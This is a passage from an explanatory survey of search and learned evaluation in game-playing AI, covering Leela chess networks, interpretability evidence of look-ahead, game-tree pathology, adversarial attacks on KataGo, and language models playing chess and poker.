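If the original network gave a move 30% probability and the new policy π gives it 1%, that move adds 0.3 × log 30 = 1.02 to the penalty. A move that goes from 1% to 30% contributes only −0.03. The penalty thus discourages the network from giving low probability to moves that ranked highly in Leela's search.

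After 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo stronger than the original. In a direct match it won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321. This small gain is probably slightly overestimated, because the version was chosen as the best of many. It also solved 94.7% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. A different version, which learned directly from puzzle solutions, solved 96.8% of the puzzles but was 258 Elo weaker in games, so puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to playing strength.

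Miłosz and colleagues also looked at 6,840 puzzle positions in which the original network chose a wrong move. Whether training corrected the mistake depended on how much probability the right move had at the start:

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

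The new training mostly promoted moves that the search-trained network had already ranked second or third. It didn't make the network much stronger without search, which suggests that learning to guide a search is not the main reason Leela's raw network is weak. But the training was short and was designed to keep the network close to its starting point. A network trained from the beginning to play without search might turn out differently, as KLENT's results on small boards suggest.

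### Search in the training data

All of these chess networks learned from search, even though they can play without it:

| Network | What it learned from | Search behind the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss's transformers | Stockfish's estimates for every legal move | 50 milliseconds per move |
| Mészáros's transformer | Stockfish's best move | 50 milliseconds per legal move |
| Chessformer's playing network | Visit shares and results of Leela's games | 600 positions per move |
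| Miłosz's networks | A search-trained Leela network, then self-play without search | None in the second stage |
| The Generals.io agent | Wins and losses in self-play | None |

In chess, developers moved the search from play to training. Stockfish used the equivalent of 24 years of processor time on Ruoss's data, and the network then reused those results in every game. It could also apply what it learned to new positions, rather than only recall stored answers. Chessformer's developers found that networks trained on games by different types of Leela network reached nearly the same strength. They concluded that the strength of the player that produces the data, including its search, matters far more than the type of network that player uses.

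The Generals.io agent is the clearest case here of superhuman play without explicit search in either training or play. It learned its policy and value estimates only from games that it played without search, by trying actions and learning from the results. AlphaZero and Leela, by contrast, needed search to find better moves for their networks to imitate.

### How to look for look-ahead inside a network

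A network without a search procedure might still work through future moves in its layers. Ruoss and colleagues raised this possibility when they compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of a set of puzzles, so extra layers stopped helping at around 16. These scores can't show what the layers do, so researchers have to examine the network's internal numbers.

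In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with one of Leela's transformers, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares has its own list of numbers, called activations, and every layer updates all 64 lists. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one square's list to another's.

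The first of their two main methods is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a position and record the probability of the best move.
2. Run it on an altered position, for example with one piece added or removed.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer, replace the activations of one square with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the best move changes.

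Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's activations at a given layer with those from an altered version of the position. They then measured the change in the log odds of the best move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. If the log odds fall sharply, that square's activations contained information the network needed at that layer. They chose alterations that greatly changed this network's output but hardly affected a weaker network's, so that the test would focus on more than simple patterns.

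The second method is probing, which trains a small model to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The same uncertainty applies to an attention head that Straka and colleagues found in the Generals.io agent. The head focused on the likely location of the opponent's hidden base. After the two armies had met, but before the base was visible, its strongest focus was within one 3-by-3 block of the right place on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing. They did not test whether changing the head would change the agent's moves, so the head's role in play is unknown.

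### Evidence of future moves

Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that their Leela network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single winning line of at least three moves, beginning with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

They found that the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching that square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the remaining 61 squares, which exclude the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

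One attention head seemed to carry information back from the third move to the first. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the entry between those two moves' destinations reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Other heads followed the movement of particular pieces, and blocking what they passed on from the third move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

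A probe also predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Cruz found more heads of this kind in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that the network solved, so they could not tell how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the others. The opponent's reply also mattered less than the third move, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious.

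### One line or many branches

Searching means comparing several lines of play, not just following one. Jenner and colleagues tested only the winning line, and stated that they had not tested whether the network compares several.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* comes closer to this question. The researchers broke BT4's activations into features, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable facts such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". For each of the network's two most probable moves, they found the 100 features that most affected its probability, then measured the overlap:

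overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

The overlap between the two moves' features averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features if each move has 100. It fell to 1.63% when the network clearly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Changing a feature also affected other features for the same move more than those for the alternative. The network thus seems to assess candidate moves largely separately and at the same time.

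This is evidence that the network considers several first moves, but not that it builds and compares a tree of replies. Part of the separation may also come from the network's design, since it calculates each move's score from the activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. To demonstrate a search, researchers would need to find at least two continuations inside the network and show that making one look worse changes the choice between them.

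How well BT4 finds forced checkmates gives a rough idea of how far its calculation extends. Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network, playing by policy, found every move. The last column divides each result by the one before, to estimate how often the network finds the first move if the rest is as hard as an ordinary mate of that length:

| Moves to checkmate | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
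|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network gradually becomes less reliable as the mate gets longer. It does the same amount of computation for every position, whereas an explicit search can continue until it has checked all the opponent's defences.

Leela's networks learned from search results, which may have encouraged them to look ahead, but planning can apparently develop without such data. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites Bush and colleagues (2025) for evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. That network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which does not use search to produce training targets. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan does not have to account for replies.

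### Winning moves that the network finds and drops

Looking ahead correctly doesn't guarantee that the network plays the right move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies a technique called the logit lens to the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The logit lens skips the remaining layers' updates and converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into a policy, which shows what move the network would play if it stopped there.

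In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers collected 8,648 difficult examples and called them forgotten puzzles. About 46% ended in checkmate, and 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. The right move was usually a check or a capture, but the network chose a quiet move in 68% of cases.

The look-ahead itself still worked. Patching and attention tests gave results similar to those for solved puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. They tested this by measuring how much each layer's policy π favours a feature c, such as the safety of the player's king:

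Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(current position)], summed over the legal moves m

Moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats ranked increasingly high in later layers. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes. This supports their explanation, although puzzles are designed to reward bold moves, so the same change might not help in ordinary games.

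*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar mistake in BT4. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. The researchers traced the error to features that made the network too confident in its defence. A program that tried each legal move and tested for checkmate would have found the win.

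In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move its policy chose. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these positions, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. The network would therefore have learned to play these moves if the positions had appeared in its training data, so the mistakes don't come from what training rewards. With enough search, the full engine also finds the right moves during play.

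## Why search helps an imperfect evaluation, and when it does harm

Leela's search finds winning moves that its network misses, even though every estimate in the search comes from that network. Using an imperfect evaluation many times does not automatically give a better answer. Researchers have explained in several ways why search helps, and they have found games in which searching further makes a program play worse.

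### Improving one decision at a time

Training adjusts weights that are used for every position, so a change that corrects errors in one position can cause errors in others, whereas a search result applies only to the current position. Jones used this difference to explain how a modest amount of search can replace a large amount of training in Hex. Kubicek and colleagues' retraining method fits this explanation, since its changes help in the current situation but may harm play elsewhere.

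This difference explains why search takes little computation, but not why it gives better answers. Jones also mentioned a simple model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computation then wins two thirds of the time, which matches the result in Hex. In this model, playing amounts to picking the best from a pool of strategies. The model does not fit Connect Four or Pentago, where doubling the training helps much less.

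### Later positions are easier to judge

A program can often judge a position more accurately after a few more moves, for example once an exchange of pieces is over. Suppose White can play A, which wins, or B, which loses. Black has two replies to each move. Both replies to A leave White winning, while one reply to B wins for Black and the other is a blunder.

The evaluation labels each position a win or a loss for White, and its errors are independent. If it labels A a win with probability a, and B a win with probability b, White makes the right choice with probability

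½ × (1 + a − b)

This assumes that White chooses at random when both moves get the same label. With search, a move counts as a win only if the evaluation labels both of Black's replies as wins for White:

| Position evaluated | Error rate | a | b | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After White's move | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| After Black's reply | 10% | 81% | 9% | 86% |
| After Black's reply | 20% | 64% | 16% | 74% |
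| After Black's reply | 30% | 49% | 21% | 64% |

Search helps here only if the error rate falls from 30% to below about 24%. Otherwise the extra labels give the program more chances to make a mistake.

Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argued that lower error in deeper searches is enough to explain the success of minimax. In chess, positions do not simply become easier to evaluate as the game nears its end. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, noted that the chess evaluations of the time were notoriously inaccurate in endgames, yet deeper search still helped. Stockfish's quiescence search relies on positions being easier to judge at the end of an exchange than in the middle of one.

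### Hard positions need more computation

A network does the same amount of work on every position, while a search can continue for as long as a hard position requires. Leela's BT4 network, for example, became less reliable as forced checkmates got longer.

Ladders pose a similar difficulty in Go. In a ladder, a player chases a group of stones across the board by threatening to capture it on every move, and the result may depend on a single stone far away. Beginners learn to work out ladders, but ELF OpenGo often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). ELF OpenGo used search, so search alone does not guarantee that a program will follow the right line far enough. KataGo's network receives a hand-designed input that marks the stones a ladder can capture.

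Complexity theory offers a more formal version of this argument. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n by n board is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial such as n². A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME have been proved to need more than polynomial time, so no program can find the winner of every position on every size of board in polynomial time.

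The theorem doesn't settle whether a program needs search on an 8 by 8 board, for several reasons:

- It describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a sufficiently large table could list the right move for each one.
- It assumes that games can last exponentially long. With a draw rule that limits games to polynomial length, generalised chess is PSPACE-complete, as Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, explain. The proof that some EXPTIME problems need more than polynomial time does not cover PSPACE.
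- It concerns the hardest positions, which may never occur in play. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein themselves wrote that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions".
- It limits search too. A search that examines only a polynomial number of positions cannot solve generalised chess either.

Fraenkel later pointed out that nim can have more possible moves than chess and still have an easy winning strategy, so chess might also have one that nobody has found. The evidence that extra computation helps in hard positions therefore comes from experiments such as the checkmate puzzles, not from this theorem.

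### Game-tree pathology

In the last row of the table for moves A and B, looking one ply further lowers the chance of the right choice from 70% to 64%. The harm grows if the search goes deeper and the error rate stays at 30%. Suppose that a player who can win always has one winning move and one losing move, while a player in a lost position has two losing moves:

| Plies searched | Chance of the right choice |
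|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 53% |

As the search deepens, both moves get the same label more often, so the program has to guess. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that for a large class of regular trees the choice becomes random as depth increases, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

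Nau later found the effect in a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of random 1s and 0s. Two players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single square decides the winner. The evaluation counts the remaining 1s.

Nau then changed only how the board was filled. Each branch of the game tree received a random +1 or −1, and a final square became a one if the branches leading to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring positions share most of their branches, so their values are similar. The results for decisions 14 moves before the end were very different:

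| Game | Right choices at depth 1 | Right choices at depth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's game | 60.1% | 50.1% |
| Version with related values | 87.7% | 98.1% |

Pearl's game also shows that search can do harm even when later positions are easier to evaluate. A one-ply search chose correctly 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. The evaluation improved as the game went on, but not fast enough to offset the errors that minimax added.

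Chess and checkers are usually thought to avoid pathology because their positions resemble those in Nau's second game. A player with a large advantage usually still has it after most sensible moves. In the example with moves A and B, suppose that both replies to B won for Black. With a 30% error rate, search would then mistake B for a win only 9% of the time, and the chance of the right choice would stay at 70%. Search would improve that chance if the evaluation were any more accurate at the deeper positions.

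The timing of wins may also matter. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran the same program with two evaluations. Minimax was pathological when the evaluation detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it detected them at various levels. Chess games can end in checkmate at many depths, so a search gets some exact results among its estimates.

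In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tried to reconcile the competing explanations. They found that pathology was most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation with few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it did appear in parts of chess and in some versions of kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. Zuckerman and colleagues also note that deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs in popular games.

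Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can also make worse decisions when it searches more. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which a player who can win always has at least one winning move. Each of the other moves loses with a probability called the critical rate. When this rate was 1, more search made a standard form of MCTS play worse in all the settings tested. At a rate of 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

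Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to judge the results of moves, and estimated that about 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. However, they drew the evaluations in their artificial games at random, so errors in neighbouring positions were unrelated. They left open whether MCTS becomes pathological in real games. Leela and KataGo improve steadily with larger searches, which suggests that it usually does not.

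### How choosing the best estimate selects errors

A search that compares many estimates and takes the highest tends to choose one that is too high. Suppose ten moves all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages about +0.15. With 100 moves, it averages about +0.25.

This can lead to bad choices when a program knows some moves better than others. Suppose that a familiar move has a value of +0.2, which the program estimates exactly. The alternatives are unfamiliar moves with a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.15:

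| Unfamiliar moves | Chance that one of them looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 30 | 94% |

In a two-player search, the player's choices favor positions that the evaluation overrates, and the opponent's choices favor positions that it underrates, so the errors partly offset each other. Any remaining bias may be harmless, because raising every move's score by the same amount does not change which move is best. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found that minimax with a noisy evaluation biased the scores in the endgame of king and rook against king. They argued that this bias had hidden the benefit of minimax in earlier studies.

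Evaluation errors do more damage when they favour a particular kind of position, because the search then steers towards those positions. AlphaZero limits this risk by directing most simulations to moves that its policy network gives a high prior probability. Averaging the simulation results also reduces the influence of a single error, but it can hide a short forced loss.

### Shallow traps

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman called a chess position a level-k trap if the opponent can force a win from it in k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies always finds the trap. In roughly 12% of the positions reached after 47 plies in 200 grandmaster games, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or lower.

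They then gave MCTS about as much computation as minimax needed to find each trap. The next table shows the results for four positions. A correct evaluation of the trap move would be −1:

| Level of the trap | MCTS's estimate for its preferred move | MCTS's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

For the deeper traps, MCTS rated its preferred move and a forced loss almost equally. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap and allowed it ten times as many positions as minimax needed. MCTS detected the level-3 trap, but its estimates for the level-5 and level-7 traps generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 case, it spent nearly 95% of its simulations on lines deeper than the forced win.

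It can be hard for MCTS to detect a winning line for the opponent that requires the right move at every turn. Until the search concentrates on those moves, it averages their results with those of many harmless alternatives. Go has few traps of this kind, since territory usually decides the game and a sudden end is unlikely. Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that this was why MCTS had succeeded in Go and failed in chess.

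AlphaZero and Leela later used MCTS very successfully in chess because a learned policy can direct the search to forcing moves early. The 2010 results therefore apply to MCTS without such a policy. Even with a learned policy, a program can miss a loss only a few moves away if its network gives the decisive moves too little probability.

### Attacks on KataGo

Some of the most striking failures of search come from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It tricked the network into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

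The team then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Amateur players can beat this adversary, so it does not win through general skill at Go. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not make it safe:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
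| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The two larger searches ran without the passing rule, but omitting it made little difference at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, while the adversary used only 600 visits.

KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its network misjudged the ring throughout the search tree, so looking at more positions mostly repeated the same mistake. The search could correct the estimate only when it reached the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program. Each program had 100,000 visits per move.

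From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. A network from May 2023 lost none of 50 games to the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, the adversary won 17.5%, though over only 40 games.

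*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports tests of stronger defences. The researchers trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks and against a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, to find out whether KataGo's design caused the weakness:

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
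|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
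| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing. Searching more also made this attack less effective. More search therefore removes some weaknesses, but others remain even with far more search than the program needs to beat any human in a normal game.

The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network is not the cause. The researchers suspected self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet opponents who create such rings. Training protected KataGo well against each fixed attack but not against new variations, so training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

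### When search pays

The theory and the experiments suggest four main conditions:

- **A correct simulator.** The program must be able to predict the position after each move. The rules provide this in chess and Go. A learned model can replace them, as in MuZero, if it is accurate for the moves that the search examines. In games with hidden information, the program also needs good guesses about what it cannot see.
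- **An evaluation better than chance.** Search needs some information about which positions are good. Chess provides a little of this even without an evaluation. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith found in 1994 that deeper search improved play when the program assigned random values to the final positions. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averages 0.97 for 30 moves and 0.83 for five, so the search favours positions with more choices.
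- **Time to think.** The program must be able to examine enough continuations before its move is due. A very small search can be worse than none if it leaves out the best move, as in the counterexample that led to Gumbel MuZero.
- **Errors that do not all point the same way.** Unrelated errors partly cancel when a program averages estimates, and equal errors cancel when it compares moves. An error that favours one kind of position does neither. Ataraxos fell to 1,733 Elo, well below its raw network, when its search could stray freely from the network's policy.

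## Language models that play games, with and without an outer search

A language model can supply much of what a search needs, including candidate moves, estimates of their value and the position after each move. It can also write out an analysis before it answers. Programmers can therefore run a search program that calls the model, or have the model analyze the position in writing. Researchers have tried both in chess, and general-purpose language models now play chess and poker without a search program.

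### A language model inside a tree search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper, tests both approaches. In external planning a programmed MCTS calls the model, while in internal planning the model writes out the search tree as text. Both versions start from a multi-action-value model (MAV), a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters. MAV has the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but it trained only on text about chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, so it cannot hold a conversation.

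Given a position, MAV writes a list of legal moves with a value for each. Its chess values come from Stockfish 16, which analysed each training position for at least a second. The team converted Stockfish's score c, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a 59% chance of winning. MAV learns to predict which of 64 ranges a move's chance of winning falls into. It can then rate the move by the most probable range or by the probability-weighted average over all the ranges. When the model played without search, averaging made it 48 Elo stronger, because many moves in a level position have the same most probable range and the average can still distinguish between them.

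Like AlphaZero's, the external search uses the PUCT formula and chooses the final move by visit counts, but it gets its priors and position values differently. MAV has no separate policy, so the program computes the priors from the move values, dividing most of the probability among the five best moves and giving every legal move a small equal share. The program values a new position at the highest of MAV's move values there.

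MAV also replaces the coded rules of the game, as MuZero's learned model does below the root. It writes out the position after each move, the legal moves and whether the game is over. On randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play, it scored at least 99.5% on every measure of this ability. When MAV's answer does not fit the required format, the program gives that branch a value of −∞ and avoids it. This check does not detect a well-formed answer that describes the wrong position.

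| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the previous row | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 10 | 40 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 76 | 114 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 43 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 26 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 52 | 729 |

The full search added 286 Elo, far less than the roughly 1,270 that 1,000 simulations added to Braun's small chess network. Search had less room to improve MAV, since MAV already compares every legal move using estimates learned from Stockfish's searches. The first 100 simulations helped particularly little. The program evaluates 16 positions at once to save time, so a search of 100 simulations can use earlier results to choose new positions only about six times. Schultz and colleagues found that the program always played better with smaller batches.

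These ratings come from games against Stockfish at several strength levels, with Stockfish given two seconds per move. The largest search rated slightly above level 19 (3,191) and well below level 20 (3,474), the highest. The levels' ratings come from a list of fast games, but MAV needed 12 minutes per move for its best result, so it could not reach these ratings at normal speeds. MAV examined only 2,000 positions per move, while Stockfish would examine about a million in its two seconds at the speed the team measured on one processor thread.

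Search also helped in the other games. In Connect Four, 1,000 simulations raised MAV's rating from 98 to 499, and in Hex, 500 simulations raised it from 713 to 1,048, though each game has its own rating scale. Without search, MAV rated moves in these two games by the most probable range, so a small part of the gain may come from averaging rather than from search.

### Writing the search tree as text

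For internal planning, Schultz and colleagues taught MAV to run a minimax search in a single response. The prompt sets the depth, from one to three plies, and the breadth, from two to five moves per position. The model lists its move values, writes out the positions after the most promising moves, evaluates the replies and carries the results back to the root. The training examples were trees of positions that Stockfish had evaluated, converted into text. They made up 40% of the data in this stage, and the rest were ordinary MAV examples.

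The model played better when it wrote out larger search trees. In one example, its first estimates favoured a move to d6, but after writing out a search of three candidate moves, it found that only a capture on g6 won.

The length of the text limits this method. A full tree with four moves per position and three plies contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 positions after the root. With five moves per position it would contain 155, and the team left trees of this size out of training because the text was too long. The external search could examine 2,000 positions.

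Internal planning is not explicit search in the sense used here, because no search program runs during it. But people still chose the algorithm, since they put minimax into the training examples and set the depth and breadth in the prompt.

### ChessLFM: a shallow search around a weaker model

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measured the effect of search on ChessLFM, a general language model with 231 million parameters that Labonne had fine-tuned to imitate Stockfish. The versions with and without search each played 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,000. ChessLFM's rating was 1,687 when it chose its move directly and 2,001 with its own three-ply search. Search increased the time per move about 32-fold, from 24 to 759 milliseconds, so each doubling of time added about 63 Elo on average.

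Better training had a similar effect without the extra time. Badanin trained a smaller network on human games, and it reached a rating of 1,890 while taking about 14 milliseconds per move. In direct games, it scored 93% against ChessLFM without search and 57.5% against ChessLFM with search. It won the second match despite its lower rating against Stockfish, which is another sign that results against a single opponent can be misleading.

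### Reasoning without a programmed tree

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model trained this way began to recheck its steps, backtrack and try other approaches in its text, although no programmer had specified a tree or a rule for choosing branches.

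DeepSeek's team had also tried MCTS. They had the model divide its answers into marked steps, searched over these steps with the help of a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. They meant to repeat this cycle, as AlphaZero does, but ran into two problems:

- A chess position has about 30 legal moves, but the next step of an argument can be almost any text. The team limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, and it then tended to get stuck on poor solutions.
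- The value model guided every step, so its errors directly affected the answers. A model that could judge partial answers accurately was hard to train and hard to keep improving.

The team concluded that MCTS could still improve answers when a good value model already existed. The training loop is what failed. In chess and Go, every finished game provides a correct result for training the evaluation, but a half-finished proof may not.

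Teaching a model to describe a search in words does not always help either. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on several kinds of chess text, then used reinforcement learning to reward good moves. One kind of text, generated with Stockfish, described alpha-beta searches in ordinary sentences, with lines of play, values and reasons for pruning. Training on this text produced a weaker final model than training on other data. The team suggested that stock phrases took up most of the text and left little room for moves and values. MAV's written trees may have helped because they were compact and MAV could already evaluate positions well.

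Two other kinds of training text produced about equally strong models. One gave only the best move, and the other gave the best line of four to six plies with the resulting change in Stockfish's score. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that did not match the move it chose, while the model trained on lines was more consistent. A model's written analysis therefore does not prove that it used that analysis to choose its move.

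### Chess: language models and specialised networks on one scale

General language models were weak at chess in 2025. OpenAI's o3 won that year's Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues noted that even leading reasoning models in the exhibition often made illegal moves or simple blunders. In another 2025 test, ChessArena, no language model beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates weak club players. Models have improved quickly since then, so these results are poor evidence about the newest ones. Kaggle's Game Arena still ranks leading language models by having them play each other.

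A language model can play moderately well without reasoning. An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, has an estimated rating of about 1,700 when it simply writes the next move.

Badanin tested two language models built for chess reasoning on the same scale as ChessLFM:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Reasoning in text | 1,112 | 0.57 |
| ChessLFM | Directly | 1,687 | 0.02 |
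| ChessLFM with search | Three-ply search | 2,001 | 0.76 |
| QUEEN | Reasoning in text | 2,354 | 35 |
| Ruoss's largest transformer | Directly | 2,505 | 0.02 |
| Matilda | Stockfish search over a network's candidate moves | 3,009 | 0.50 |

The scale depends on Stockfish's own strength setting and does not exactly match human ratings. C1 learned to solve chess problems and gets 48% of its test problems right, but in 1,000 games it drew 12 and lost the rest. QUEEN, which Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen published in October 2026, is much stronger. It connects a language model to a separate network that reads the board, so its rating does not show how much the written reasoning contributes. In 6–11% of cases QUEEN's answer was missing or illegal, and Badanin's program had it choose again from the legal moves.

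QUEEN spent about 1,500 times as long on each move as Ruoss's searchless transformer, but its rating was still about 150 points lower. For chess alone, a specialised network therefore uses computation far more efficiently, and adding a real engine's search makes the play stronger still. QUEEN's advantage is that it can explain its moves.

### Poker: no search against a superhuman program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game that Libratus played. The opponent was GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that combines a neural network with strategy calculations made during play. Each model played 5,000 hands in March 2026, with no outside tools. The team reduced the effect of luck with AIVAT, the method used in the Pluribus matches.

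Results are in big blinds per 100 hands, where 1 equals 10 of the mbb per hand used for Libratus:

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 |
| Slumbot, a specialised poker program | −19.4 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
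| A player who folds whenever possible | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

In less than three years, OpenAI's models went from doing much worse than a player who always folds to losing at about the same rate as Slumbot, which won the main computer poker competition in 2018. The comparison is approximate because Slumbot's result comes from a separate 150,000-hand match in 2022. For scale, the four professionals lost by 14.7 on this measure to a different opponent, Libratus.

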